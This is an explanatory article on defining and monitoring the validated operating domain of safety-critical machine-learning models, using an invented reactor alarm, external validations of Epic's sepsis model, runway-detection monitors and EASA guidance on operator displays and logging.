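Steady production comfortably meets the requirement. Load changes have the best score but don't yet belong in the validated domain, because a model that catches only seven in ten could still get eight out of eight. The plant would need 19 events without a miss to show 85% sensitivity, so it has to find or simulate 11 more. Start-ups failed the test, which is a good reason to exclude them explicitly from the ODD. The overall sensitivity of 90% hides these differences because start-ups make up so few of the events.

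The events also have to be independent of the training data and of each other. EASA says the applicant should document the data requirements, including the independence of the training, validation and test sets, the origin of the data, and how well the data represent the intended use.

### A sepsis model beyond its evidence

The sepsis model with the 12% positive predictive value quoted earlier is a well-known case of evidence that did not carry over to a new site. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. This was a large body of evidence, but it came from other places and used a different definition of sepsis.

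Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on past records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They measured its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a stay with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially lower than its developer had reported.

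Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of them (67%), although it raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Of the stays with alerts, 843 (12%) involved sepsis. An alert therefore raised the probability of sepsis only from about 7% to 12%, and the absence of an alert lowered it only to about 5%. The model identified just 183 stays in which a patient had sepsis and the staff had not given antibiotics in time. The hospital would have had to answer alerts in about 38 stays to find one such patient.

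These patients were adults in an American hospital, the kind of people for whom Epic sold the model. Any reasonable written domain would have included them, but evidence for this site and this outcome was missing. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients. Because definitions can differ in this way, the reactor's domain has a row for the meaning of "event".

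*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations of the same model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, so a single validation was a poor guide to how the model would perform elsewhere. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that researchers who compared nine hospitals in one network suggested such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill and sepsis is rarer.

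### The second version and its written limits

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes how the first version used the same coefficients everywhere, while the second trains on each hospital's own records with a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

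The study also gives enough detail to define a medical model's validated domain in a few lines. For one of these hospitals, the definition might read: adults aged 18 or over, in the emergency department or admitted to this hospital; a model tuned on this hospital's past patients; scores valid from the first blood count or from one hour after evaluation starts, whichever is earlier. The last condition follows a recommendation from Epic, which had found in internal tests that scores varied too much before then. This condition excludes more patients than one might expect.

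| Health system | Sepsis cases without a usable score | Threshold that catches 60% of the rest | Positive predictive value | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 30.1% | 14 | 13% | 42% |
| Oregon | 15.4% | 29 | 26% | 51% |
| Emory | 9.8% | 37 | 25% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 20.0% | 35 | 20% | 48% |

The last column multiplies the 60% sensitivity by the share of sepsis cases that had a usable score. At Michigan, three in ten patients with sepsis met the criteria in the first hour before any blood count was available, so a sensitivity of 60% inside the domain means 42% overall. A nurse there needs to know that the absence of an alarm in the first hour is not evidence against sepsis. The thresholds differ so much that copying one from another hospital would be a serious mistake.

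The 2026 study did not report results separately for emergency departments, wards and intensive care, and the model did better at sites where more of the sepsis began before or soon after arrival. A ward that mainly wants to catch sepsis developing in hospital therefore can't assume that the published figures apply to it. All four systems had tuned the model, so the results don't apply to an untuned copy. The alerts may also have prompted some of the antibiotic and culture orders that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look better than it was. However, the rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived.

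In August 2025, before this validation appeared, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models ranked patients less well and less consistently in external tests than in Epic's own, and called for local validation.

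### The reactor's readings one by one and together

Once the validated domain is defined, software can compare each case with it. In the invented reactor alarm, temperature is at +2.0, pressure at +0.5 and coolant flow at −1.5. All three lie between −3 and +3, so the case passes a range check.

A joint check also asks whether the readings fit together. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large if it goes against the correlations in the reference data. For the reactor, temperature T and pressure P correlate at 0.9, and flow F is independent of both. The squared distance is then

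D² = (T² − 2 × 0.9 × T × P + P²) / (1 − 0.9²) + F²

= (4 − 1.8 + 0.25) / 0.19 + 2.25 = 15.1

If the readings are normally distributed, 99% of ordinary cases have a squared distance below 11.3, a limit from the chi-squared distribution for three readings. The present case exceeds that limit, and only about one ordinary case in 600 would lie this far out.

To see what is odd about the case, one can split the same sum differently:

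D² = T² + (P − 0.9 × T)² / 0.19 + F² = 4.0 + 8.9 + 2.25

The middle term makes up more than half of the total. Pressure normally rises with temperature, and at this temperature it should be about +1.8, but it is +0.5. If the pressure had been +1.8, the squared distance would have been 6.25, and the case would have passed with a higher risk score.

The alarm could still be correct even though the case failed the check. A leak could hold the pressure down while the reactor overheats, or one of the two gauges could be wrong. If the true temperature were +1.1, as in the false alarm that no feature attribution could expose, the squared distance would be 4.7 and nothing about the case would be unusual. So the joint check, unlike the list of contributions, gives the operator a reason to look at the second thermometer. An hour before the alarm, with temperature at +1.8 and flow at its average, the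 distance was already 9.8. A mismatch that old suggests a faulty gauge or a slow leak more than the drop in coolant flow.

### How far to trust the joint check

Whether the case passes depends heavily on the correlation. If it were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the squared distance would be 9.6 and the case would pass. With 30 independent records, an estimated correlation of 0.9 is compatible with true values from about 0.80 to 0.95, so the engineers need many more records. A month of one-minute readings may contain far fewer independent records than readings.

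The reference data matter just as much, and they should come from the validated domain, including upsets. If the engineers use only data from normal operation, the check will reject many real emergencies because they are unusual, and the operator will read that the model can't be relied on when it is right. Even with upsets included, one average and one set of correlations describe only a single cluster of cases. If the plant runs in a cool mode and a hot mode, the average lies between them and gets a distance of zero, although the reactor may never have operated there. Each mode then needs its own check.

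A limit of 99% also rejects 1% of ordinary cases by design. At one case a minute, that is about 14 rejections a day, most of them while no alarm is sounding. Running the checks only during alarms would miss the burst cooling pipe, which raised no alarm with the flow meter at +5.0. If they run all the time, both checks catch it, the range check because of the flow and the joint check because the squared distance is 37.9. The plant could use a looser limit while the alarm is silent. At 99.9% the limit is 16.3, which gives between one and two rejections a day and still catches the burst pipe by a wide margin.

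### Deriving a domain from data

Engineers can write out the combinations of three readings themselves, but with dozens of readings they often can't say in advance which combinations occur. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), also from DLR, proposes deriving the ODD from recorded cases. It splits a domain into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters constrain each other, such as a car's smallest possible turning circle at a given speed.

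The simplest way to enclose a set of points is a convex hull, the shape a rubber sheet would take if stretched around them. It can take in ground where no case has ever been, such as the gap between a cool and a hot operating mode. Christensen and colleagues instead place a small bell-shaped hill on every recorded case, with a height of 1 at the case itself. A new case x gets a value αᵢ(x) from each hill, and the values combine into one measure of membership:

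α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

The result is near 1 for cases close to recorded ones and near 0 for cases far from all of them. In a toy example for the reactor, three recorded cases have temperatures of 0, +1.0 and +2.0 and pressures of 0, +0.9 and +1.8, respectively, and each hill has a width of 0.5. A new case halfway between the two hotter ones gets 0.65. The present alarm, with its low pressure, gets 0.13. With a threshold of 0.3, the new case would be inside the validated domain and the present alarm outside it.

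In the full method, the distance to neighbouring cases sets the width of each hill, and held-out cases set the threshold by conformal calibration, so that the method wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of good cases. The developer can also supply cases known to lie outside the domain. If one of them scores too high, the software shrinks the hill that contributes most to its score, and repeats this until every such case is safely outside. The order of the data doesn't affect the result, which helps an authority reproduce it. Christensen and colleagues prove that the procedure ends, and they tried the method on synthetic problems and one aviation case. They chose not to use neural networks as domain checkers because a trained checker would need its own assurance and its own ODD.

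A domain made this way describes the conditions in which the plant has operated. If the engineers derive it from the training data, that data will fit it almost perfectly, and nobody will notice that load changes or a second recipe are missing. EASA's process starts with written conditions and then moves to the data that represent them. The derived domain is therefore most useful as a check on the written one. If it includes a region that the experts excluded, someone should find out what the plant was doing there. If it does not cover part of the written domain, the engineers need more data or a narrower claim. Neither domain reflects test results unless the developer marks failed test cases as outside it.

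### Three monitors on an approach to a runway

Dario and colleagues sort runtime monitors by what they compare a case with. An ODD monitor applies the written rules, often using extra sensors, and is comparatively easy to verify. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks for inputs unlike the training data. A model-scope monitor checks how the model handles the input, for example by examining its internal values, sudden jumps in its output, or disagreement within an ensemble. The first two can reject a case before the model runs. For the reactor, the mode signal would feed an ODD monitor. The Mahalanobis check is an OOD monitor if its reference data are the training data.

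Much of the literature uses "OOD" for methods that read a network's internal values. Dario and colleagues classify these methods as model-scope monitors, because an odd internal value could come from a strange input or from the model mishandling an ordinary one. A purchaser should ask which signal a supplier's "OOD detector" reads.

They tried one monitor of each kind on a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Their ODD required distinct runway markings, a fully visible runway, clear daylight, good weather, and an aircraft inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone sets limits on six numbers, including distance along the track (0.08 to 3 nautical miles), angle of approach and roll. The public data set they used records position and attitude but not weather, so they could check only the cone. Of its 12,212 training images, 7,868 (64%) lay inside. A team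 that trained on the whole set and cited this ODD would have wrongly described the other 36% of its training data.

They removed the other images and split the rest by runway, because pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have put near-duplicates of the training images in the test set. They trained the model on 6,410 images from 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 other runways. Some of the test images lay outside the domain. The model erred on 20.2% of the test images, meaning that it missed the runway, marked something else, or drew a box that overlapped too little with the true one.

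The ODD monitor checked the cone. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the image is) and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images. The model-scope monitor recorded the ranges of values in the network's last layer during correct detections, then rejected any detection whose values fell outside those ranges. The first three columns of figures are published shares of all test images, and the last two are calculated from them.

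| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Sound images rejected | Rejections that were justified | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| ODD and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% | 17.6% |
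| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images, and only 24% of those rejections were justified. The error rate among the accepted images was still 17.7%, so a pilot who saw only accepted results would meet an error in about one image in six, compared with one in five without the monitors.

A monitor that rejected images at random would be right to reject them 20.2% of the time. The ODD and OOD monitors did hardly better than that on these images. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two rejected a further 13% of all images without lowering the error rate among the accepted ones. Dario and colleagues argue that the three monitors complement each other because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. But the gains would add up about as well if each monitor caught a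 random fifth of the errors, so this is weak evidence that each catches a different kind of threat.

The ODD monitor has to reject cases outside the written domain, so for certification it is right to reject such a case even if the model would have found the runway. But the cone was a poor guide to where this model fails, because the model erred on about 22% of the images outside it and about 20% of those inside. The figure inside the cone is more worrying, because the designers trained the model for those conditions, and no monitor in this experiment came close to making up for such a high failure rate. Dario and colleagues say that the rejection rates are too high for use in safety-critical systems.

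### Damaged images

The second experiment shows the kind of problem the OOD monitor is meant to catch. Dario and colleagues damaged the same 2,212 images in five ways (too much brightness, defocus, fog, frosted-glass blur and random noise), each at three levels of severity. The recorded position of the aircraft stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not have detected the damage. The model did worse on every damaged set, with errors on 24% to 82% of the images.

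The OOD monitor let no error through in six of the 15 sets, but it rejected all or nearly all the images in each. In five of the sets, the share of images that were errors it caught and the share that were images the model got right but the monitor rejected sum to 100%, so it accepted nothing. In the sixth, which had light noise, it rejected 99.8%. Rejecting everything is sensible for heavy noise, where the model was wrong on 82% of the images. With light noise, the model was right on 68% of the images, and the monitor rejected practically all of those. Zero missed errors is therefore weak evidence of a good monitor unless one also knows how many cases it accepted.

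With frosted blur, the OOD and model-scope monitors caught most of the model's errors only at the highest severity. At the lightest level they missed about two thirds of them. At medium severity the model erred on 38.6% of the images, and the monitors caught errors on 11.2% and missed them on 27.5%. They also rejected so many images the model got right that the error rate among the accepted ones was 41%, slightly higher than with no monitor. One likely reason is that the OOD monitor checks four properties separately, like the reactor's range check, and this blur leaves each of them within its usual limits. Dario and colleagues chose such a simple method to illustrate the principle, and checking the properties jointly might work better.

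A plant can run the same kind of test by altering its own stored cases to imitate a gauge that drifts, sticks or lags. The reactor's joint check detects much smaller errors in the thermometer than in the flow gauge. Starting from average readings, it rejects the case once the thermometer is wrong by about 1.5 standard deviations, because the pressure no longer fits the temperature reading. The flow doesn't correlate with any of the model's other inputs, so the flow gauge can be wrong by 2.9 standard deviations without either check rejecting the case.

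Suppose the reactor is hot, with temperature at +2.0, a matching pressure of +1.8 and a true flow of −1.5. With the correct flow reading, the model would put the risk at 0.90. If the flow gauge instead reads +1.4, the log-odds fall to −1.24 and the risk to 0.22, so no alarm sounds. The squared distance is 6.0, so the joint check also passes. To catch this fault, the plant needs a signal from outside the model, such as a second flow meter or a comparison of the flow with the position of the coolant valve. The test report should list the fault as one that the monitors missed.

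## Telling the user that a case lies outside the domain, and what to do then

The reactor alarm has failed its joint check because the pressure is too low for the temperature, and the screen has to show the operator this. The failed check establishes only that the plant lacks test evidence for readings like these, not whether the reactor is overheating.

### What "outside" and "inside" mean

The risk depends heavily on what caused the mismatch. If the thermometer reads 0.9 standard deviations too high, the risk is 0.46, just under the alarm threshold. If the pressure gauge has stuck and the true pressure is +1.8, the risk is 0.90. If the reactor has a leak, both gauges may be right, and nobody can quantify the risk because the (invented) test set contains no leaks. An operator who took "outside the domain" to mean "false alarm" would dismiss the alarm in all three cases.

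An alarm can also be false inside the domain. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested two chest X-ray classifiers at their home site, where the researchers had tuned the thresholds, and at two new sites. Only 36% and 34% of the findings that the two classifiers flagged at home were correct, compared with 37% to 53% at the new sites. Anyone who trusted the flags at home and dismissed them elsewhere would have dismissed the ones that were more often correct. The higher figures don't show that the classifiers worked better at the new sites, because the share of correct flags also depends on how common each finding is.

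The wording should therefore describe the evidence accurately, for example "Not tested for readings like these." "Unreliable" can lead the operator to dismiss the alarm, and "low confidence" sounds like it refers to the model's own probability, which may be very high even when the case is unlike any in its data.

### When there is no alarm

Outside the domain, the operator also needs a message when the model raises no alarm. In the base-rate calculation, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of an event from 1% to about 0.1%, so operators learn to find it reassuring. During start-ups, however, the invented model caught only two of six events. If 5% of start-up cases lead to overheating and the specificity is still 95%, the absence of an alarm lowers the risk only from 5% to about 3.6%, and an operator who feels as safe as during steady production badly underestimates the danger.

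The screen therefore needs a third state besides "alarm" and "no alarm", for example "Overheating model not in use: start-up. Conventional alarms only." This message should stay visible for as long as the model is out of use, so that the next shift sees it too. A blank panel is not enough. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the software covered several medical conditions and withheld only some of its predictions, and clinicians left more patients untreated after it abstained. In a control room with four models, one blank panel beside three that show "normal" might mislead people in the same way.

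### Four responses

| Response | When it fits | In the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the score | The model failed its tests in these conditions, or one of its inputs is clearly broken | Start-ups; a flow meter at +5.0 |
| Show the alarm with a warning | There is too little evidence to judge the model, and somebody can check in time | Load changes; pressure too low for the temperature |
| Fall back to conventional alarms | The score is withheld but the hazard remains | Start-ups; a broken flow meter |
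| Hand the case to a specialist | The question is difficult and can wait | The same mismatch every night for a week, without an alarm |

Some experimental evidence favours withholding a score over showing it with a warning. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) varied whether people were told that an AI system had deferred to them and whether they saw its prediction anyway. They did significantly better when they knew about the deferral but did not see the prediction. This suggests that people find it hard to disregard a prediction once they have seen it.

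A plant can only partly withhold the model's output when it comes as an alarm, because operators know from the sound that the model has found something. Silencing every alarm outside the domain would also suppress true ones, such as the start-up alarm in the earlier table. In a case like this one, a compromise is to keep the alarm and show the check before the score. The plant could also hide the 77% score until the operator has checked the second thermometer. The experiment gives some reason to try this, but it doesn't show that it works for alarms.

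Falling back to conventional alarms works only if the plant still has them and their limits make sense without the model. With limits at three standard deviations, none of them would sound in this case. The plant could tighten the temperature limit while the model is out of use, but this would cause more false alarms. In steady production, if the readings follow a bell curve, the temperature exceeds +3.0 standard deviations for about two minutes a day and +2.0 for about 33 minutes. That may be tolerable for the few hours it takes to replace a flow meter, but not for a month. Even the tighter limit can't detect a dangerous combination of moderate readings.

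A specialist can help when there is time to consult one. A process engineer asleep at home can't help with an alarm that leaves ten minutes to respond, but can investigate a recurring mismatch the next morning.

The procedure also has to cover the case where nobody finds the answer in time. With the invented costs used earlier, a check is clearly the cheapest option at a risk of 0.46 and costs about the same as cutting the feed at 0.90. If the check can't be finished before the deadline, cutting the feed costs less than doing nothing at either risk. So the instruction for this case could be: "Compare the two thermometers and have the field operator read the pressure gauge at the reactor. If there is no clear answer by the decision time, cut the feed." A suspected leak needs its own procedure.

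### EXP-18 and EXP-19

EASA covers this situation in two objectives. Under EXP-18, the user's training and instructions should include procedures for handling the possible outputs of the ODD monitoring and the output confidence monitoring. Under EXP-19, users should be told about unsafe operating conditions of the AI system early enough to take corrective action. Issue 02 gives no means of compliance for either objective. EASA (2026) took comments on a proposed Issue 03 until 12 August, so the wording may change.

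EXP-18 refers to all possible outputs, so a single instruction to "use caution" would hardly satisfy it. The reactor's operators need separate instructions for a reading out of range, a pressure that doesn't fit the temperature, an excluded operating mode, a low-confidence score and a failure of the checking software itself. If that software stops, the screen must change to "domain status unknown" instead of keeping the last result.

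EXP-19 raises the question of when to tell the operator that a case lies outside the domain. A planned start-up is known hours ahead, so the operator can learn beforehand that the model will be out of use and arrange closer supervision. A gauge breaks without warning, so the message has to come with the alarm.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a joint project of EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, which used a neural network that visually detects other aircraft as its example. According to the report, any performance guarantee on new data requires the input to fit the distribution identified during development. When the input doesn't fit, the guarantee no longer applies, although the network may still detect every aircraft. A pilot's display for such a system should distinguish "no traffic detected" from "traffic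 detection not assured", because an empty screen looks the same in both cases.

### A flag, a score, a reason or a past case

The reactor's screen could present the failed check in four ways.

| Form | Wording | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no flag | Outside tested conditions | Doesn't show where to look |
| Distance score | Distance 15.1, limit 11.3 | Means nothing to most operators |
| Named reason | Pressure has not followed temperature | May point to the wrong instrument |
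| Similar past case | Closest upset on record: same temperature, but pressure 1.3 higher | May not be similar enough to be a guide |

Designers are tempted to show a distance score because the software has already calculated it. Converting the score into a frequency, such as "seen in one ordinary case in 600", makes it easier to read, but the operator may conclude that the alarm has only one chance in 600 of being true, when the figure describes how rare the readings are.

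A named reason leads directly to a check, and seems the best of the four for a deadline of a few minutes. However, the mathematics doesn't determine which instrument to blame. The previous section split the squared distance so that most of it came from a pressure too low for the temperature. One can equally start from the pressure:

D² = P² + (T − 0.9 × P)² / 0.19 + F² = 0.25 + 12.6 + 2.25 = 15.1

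Now the temperature is too high for the pressure, and its term makes up more than four fifths of the same total. The message should therefore name both instruments, and the operator needs an independent reading to decide between them.

Similar past cases appeal to operators, who already think in terms of earlier upsets. The EXPLAIN Project built a display for copper flotation that showed a similar past situation next to sensor trends, an uncertainty band and a list of models. Operators found it helpful to see strategies that had worked before, but the historical trends could confuse them because the display drew them on top of the current ones. A more basic problem is that close matches are rare by definition outside the domain. A display that always retrieves the nearest case would show a poor match without warning, so it should list the main difference from the current situation or show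 "no similar case on record".

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) uses past cases differently. For each predicted diagnosis, the software shows the doctor typical images of that diagnosis, and the doctor tries to verify the prediction by comparison. For the reactor, the software would show the readings from three typical overheating events. The operator could see that the pressure was high in all three and wonder why it is low now.

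There is little direct evidence on how people respond to out-of-domain warnings, and the deferral experiments are the nearest substitute. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) is useful for planning a test. It sorts earlier studies of AI errors by whether the user got a cue about a single output, such as its uncertainty, or about a category of cases, such as how accurate the AI is in that context. It also distinguishes whether people become sceptical of the output, verify it or rely on it. If a domain warning made operators sceptical but did not lead them to check the second thermometer, they would only dismiss more alarms. The plant should therefore record checks separately from scepticism and reliance, and include true alarms from outside the domain in its trials.

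### Fourteen flags a day

The joint check's 1% limit gives about 14 false flags a day for one reactor, as calculated in the previous section. An operator with ten reactors would get 144 a day, nearly the whole daily allowance of 150 alarms, without counting any real alarms.

Like false alarms, the flags would come in clusters. Suppose a flagged minute has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Runs of flags then last ten minutes on average, so 14 flagged minutes a day amount to 1.4 runs. Roughly one day in four would have no flags, while one in twelve would have 40 or more. Showing one message per run instead of one per minute removes nine tenths of the messages and still reports every run.

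A persistence rule goes further and waits until the check has failed several times in a row. If false flags were independent from minute to minute, three in a row would occur about once in two years. But 81% of runs like these last at least three minutes, so the rule removes only about one message in five. It works well against electrical noise that disturbs a single reading, and poorly against a harmless but unusual state that lasts for a quarter of an hour. A supplier who assumes independence when calculating the benefit will greatly overstate it.

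Waiting for the third failure also delays the message by two minutes. This hardly matters while the alarm is silent and the mismatch is mild, but once the alarm sounds, the delay would take up two of the five minutes the operator has to decide. The domain status should therefore appear with the alarm, without waiting for repeated failures. To stop the message from flickering when the distance is close to the limit, the software can show it when the distance rises above 11.3 and remove it only when the distance falls below 7.8, the limit for 95% of ordinary cases.

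Most flags without an alarm don't need to interrupt anyone. A mild mismatch between two gauges can go on the instrument technician's list. If the model can no longer monitor the reactor, the operator needs the status message described above, with a sound only if immediate action is needed.

### The reactor's full display

Suppose the alarm sounds at 14:00. The screen could then show five lines in this order. The case, the wording and the page number are invented.

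| Line | On the screen |
|---|---|
| Alarm and deadline | Possible reactor overheating. Decide by 14:05. |
| Domain status | Not tested for readings like these: pressure has not followed temperature. Check the second thermometer and the pressure transmitter. |
| Main contributions | Compared with an average day, high temperature raised the score most, then low coolant flow. |
| Adjustable input | Coolant flow: 170 litres per minute, average 200. Before changing it, see procedure, page 12. |
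| Confidence | Model's risk figure: 77%. Not checked against outcomes for readings like these. |

The five lines contain about 70 words and take about 20 seconds to read at 200 words a minute. The first two lines take about eight seconds, within the 30 seconds that the acceptance requirements allow for learning the domain status.

The deadline comes first because it determines how much of the rest the operator can use. The domain status comes before the contributions because a faulty gauge would make the contributions wrong too. If the true temperature is +1.1, its contribution is 1.65 instead of 3.0, and coolant flow becomes the largest contributor at 1.8. An operator who read the contributions first might already have decided that temperature was the problem.

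The fourth line gives the one reading with a valve and refers to the procedure. It leaves out the counterfactual flow of 190 litres per minute because that looks too much like an instruction. Confidence comes last because the 77% is calibrated only for cases like those in the calibration data, and this case is unlike them. When a case lies inside the domain, the confidence line can read "Of 100 past cases with a score like this, about 77 led to overheating". The second line then reads "Within tested conditions", in plain text because a green tick would look like confirmation of the alarm.

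Everything else stays hidden until the operator asks for it: the size of each contribution, the distance score, the counterfactuals for each instrument, past cases and the model's version number. None of these changes what the operator should do in the first minute. The thermometer counterfactual is useful right after that because it shows that an error of 0.8 would be enough to cause the alarm, so a button next to the domain status should open it. The domain status must appear without the operator pressing a button.

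### Logs and drift

The display and its checks are right only for the plant as the engineers measured it, and plants change over time. EASA wants the monitoring results recorded (EXP-08), together with the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards (EXP-09). It expects the organisation that uses the system to use these records to monitor the safety of its operations, the supplier to assess whether the system still behaves as expected, and accident investigators to reconstruct what happened. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and should allow people to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during a deviation and, as far as possible, before it.

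For the reactor, this means storing the three readings, the score, the distance, the domain status and the model version every minute. For each alarm, the log also needs the exact text on the screen, the details the operator opened, the action taken and what turned out to be wrong. Someone has to enter that last item by hand, because the plant can't calculate how many alarms were true without it. The log also needs to include the minutes without an alarm, because a missed event has no alarm record to look up.

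Drift is a gradual change in the readings or in what they mean. EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, suggests that regulators ask applicants how they will detect data drift and falling performance after release. The number of failed checks is an indicator that is easy to track. At a 1% flag rate, the reactor should have about 432 flagged minutes in a 30-day month. Because flagged minutes come in runs, the standard deviation of this total is about 90, so only a count above roughly 610 is a clear reason to investigate. Ignoring the runs would set that threshold too low, at 475. The log should count failed checks at the strict limit even if the screen uses a looser one.

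The reference data for each version of the check must stay fixed until an engineer approves a new set. If the software always compared current readings with those from the past three months, a slowly drifting gauge would shift the reference too and never fail the check.

### Retraining and redrawing the domain

Retraining creates a new model, and the old test results don't apply to it. Until the engineers have rerun the tests, the new version has no validated domain, however similar it is to the old one. They also need to recalculate the calibration, the contributions and the counterfactuals on stored cases. Test events have to be kept out of the training data, so the engineers must choose between training and testing for a rare event that would be valuable for both, such as a load change that ended in overheating.

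Operators may expect the model to learn from their corrections at once. According to the EXPLAIN Project, retraining a complex model can take hours or days, and in a safety-critical plant testing adds more time. A "false alarm" button should therefore come with a notice that an engineer will review the case, so that operators don't expect their correction to affect the next alarm.

The plant should redraw the domain when the evidence or the plant changes. It can add load changes once the model has caught 19 independent events without a miss. After a new recipe, a different type of gauge or a rebuilt cooling system, it should suspend the affected part of the domain until new tests are complete. It must also remove any region in which the model has started to fail, and engineers should check recent results separately to find such regions. For example, if the model caught only five of the next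 ten events in steady production, the combined record would be 85 of 96, or 89%, still above the required 85%. But a model with the original sensitivity of 93% would catch five or fewer of ten events only about once in 3,000 times.

Too many flags are a poor reason to widen the domain. An engineer could cut false flags by nine tenths by raising the limit for the joint check from 11.3 to 16.3. But the present alarm, at a distance of 15.1, would then appear as "Within tested conditions", although nobody had tested the model on any more cases.
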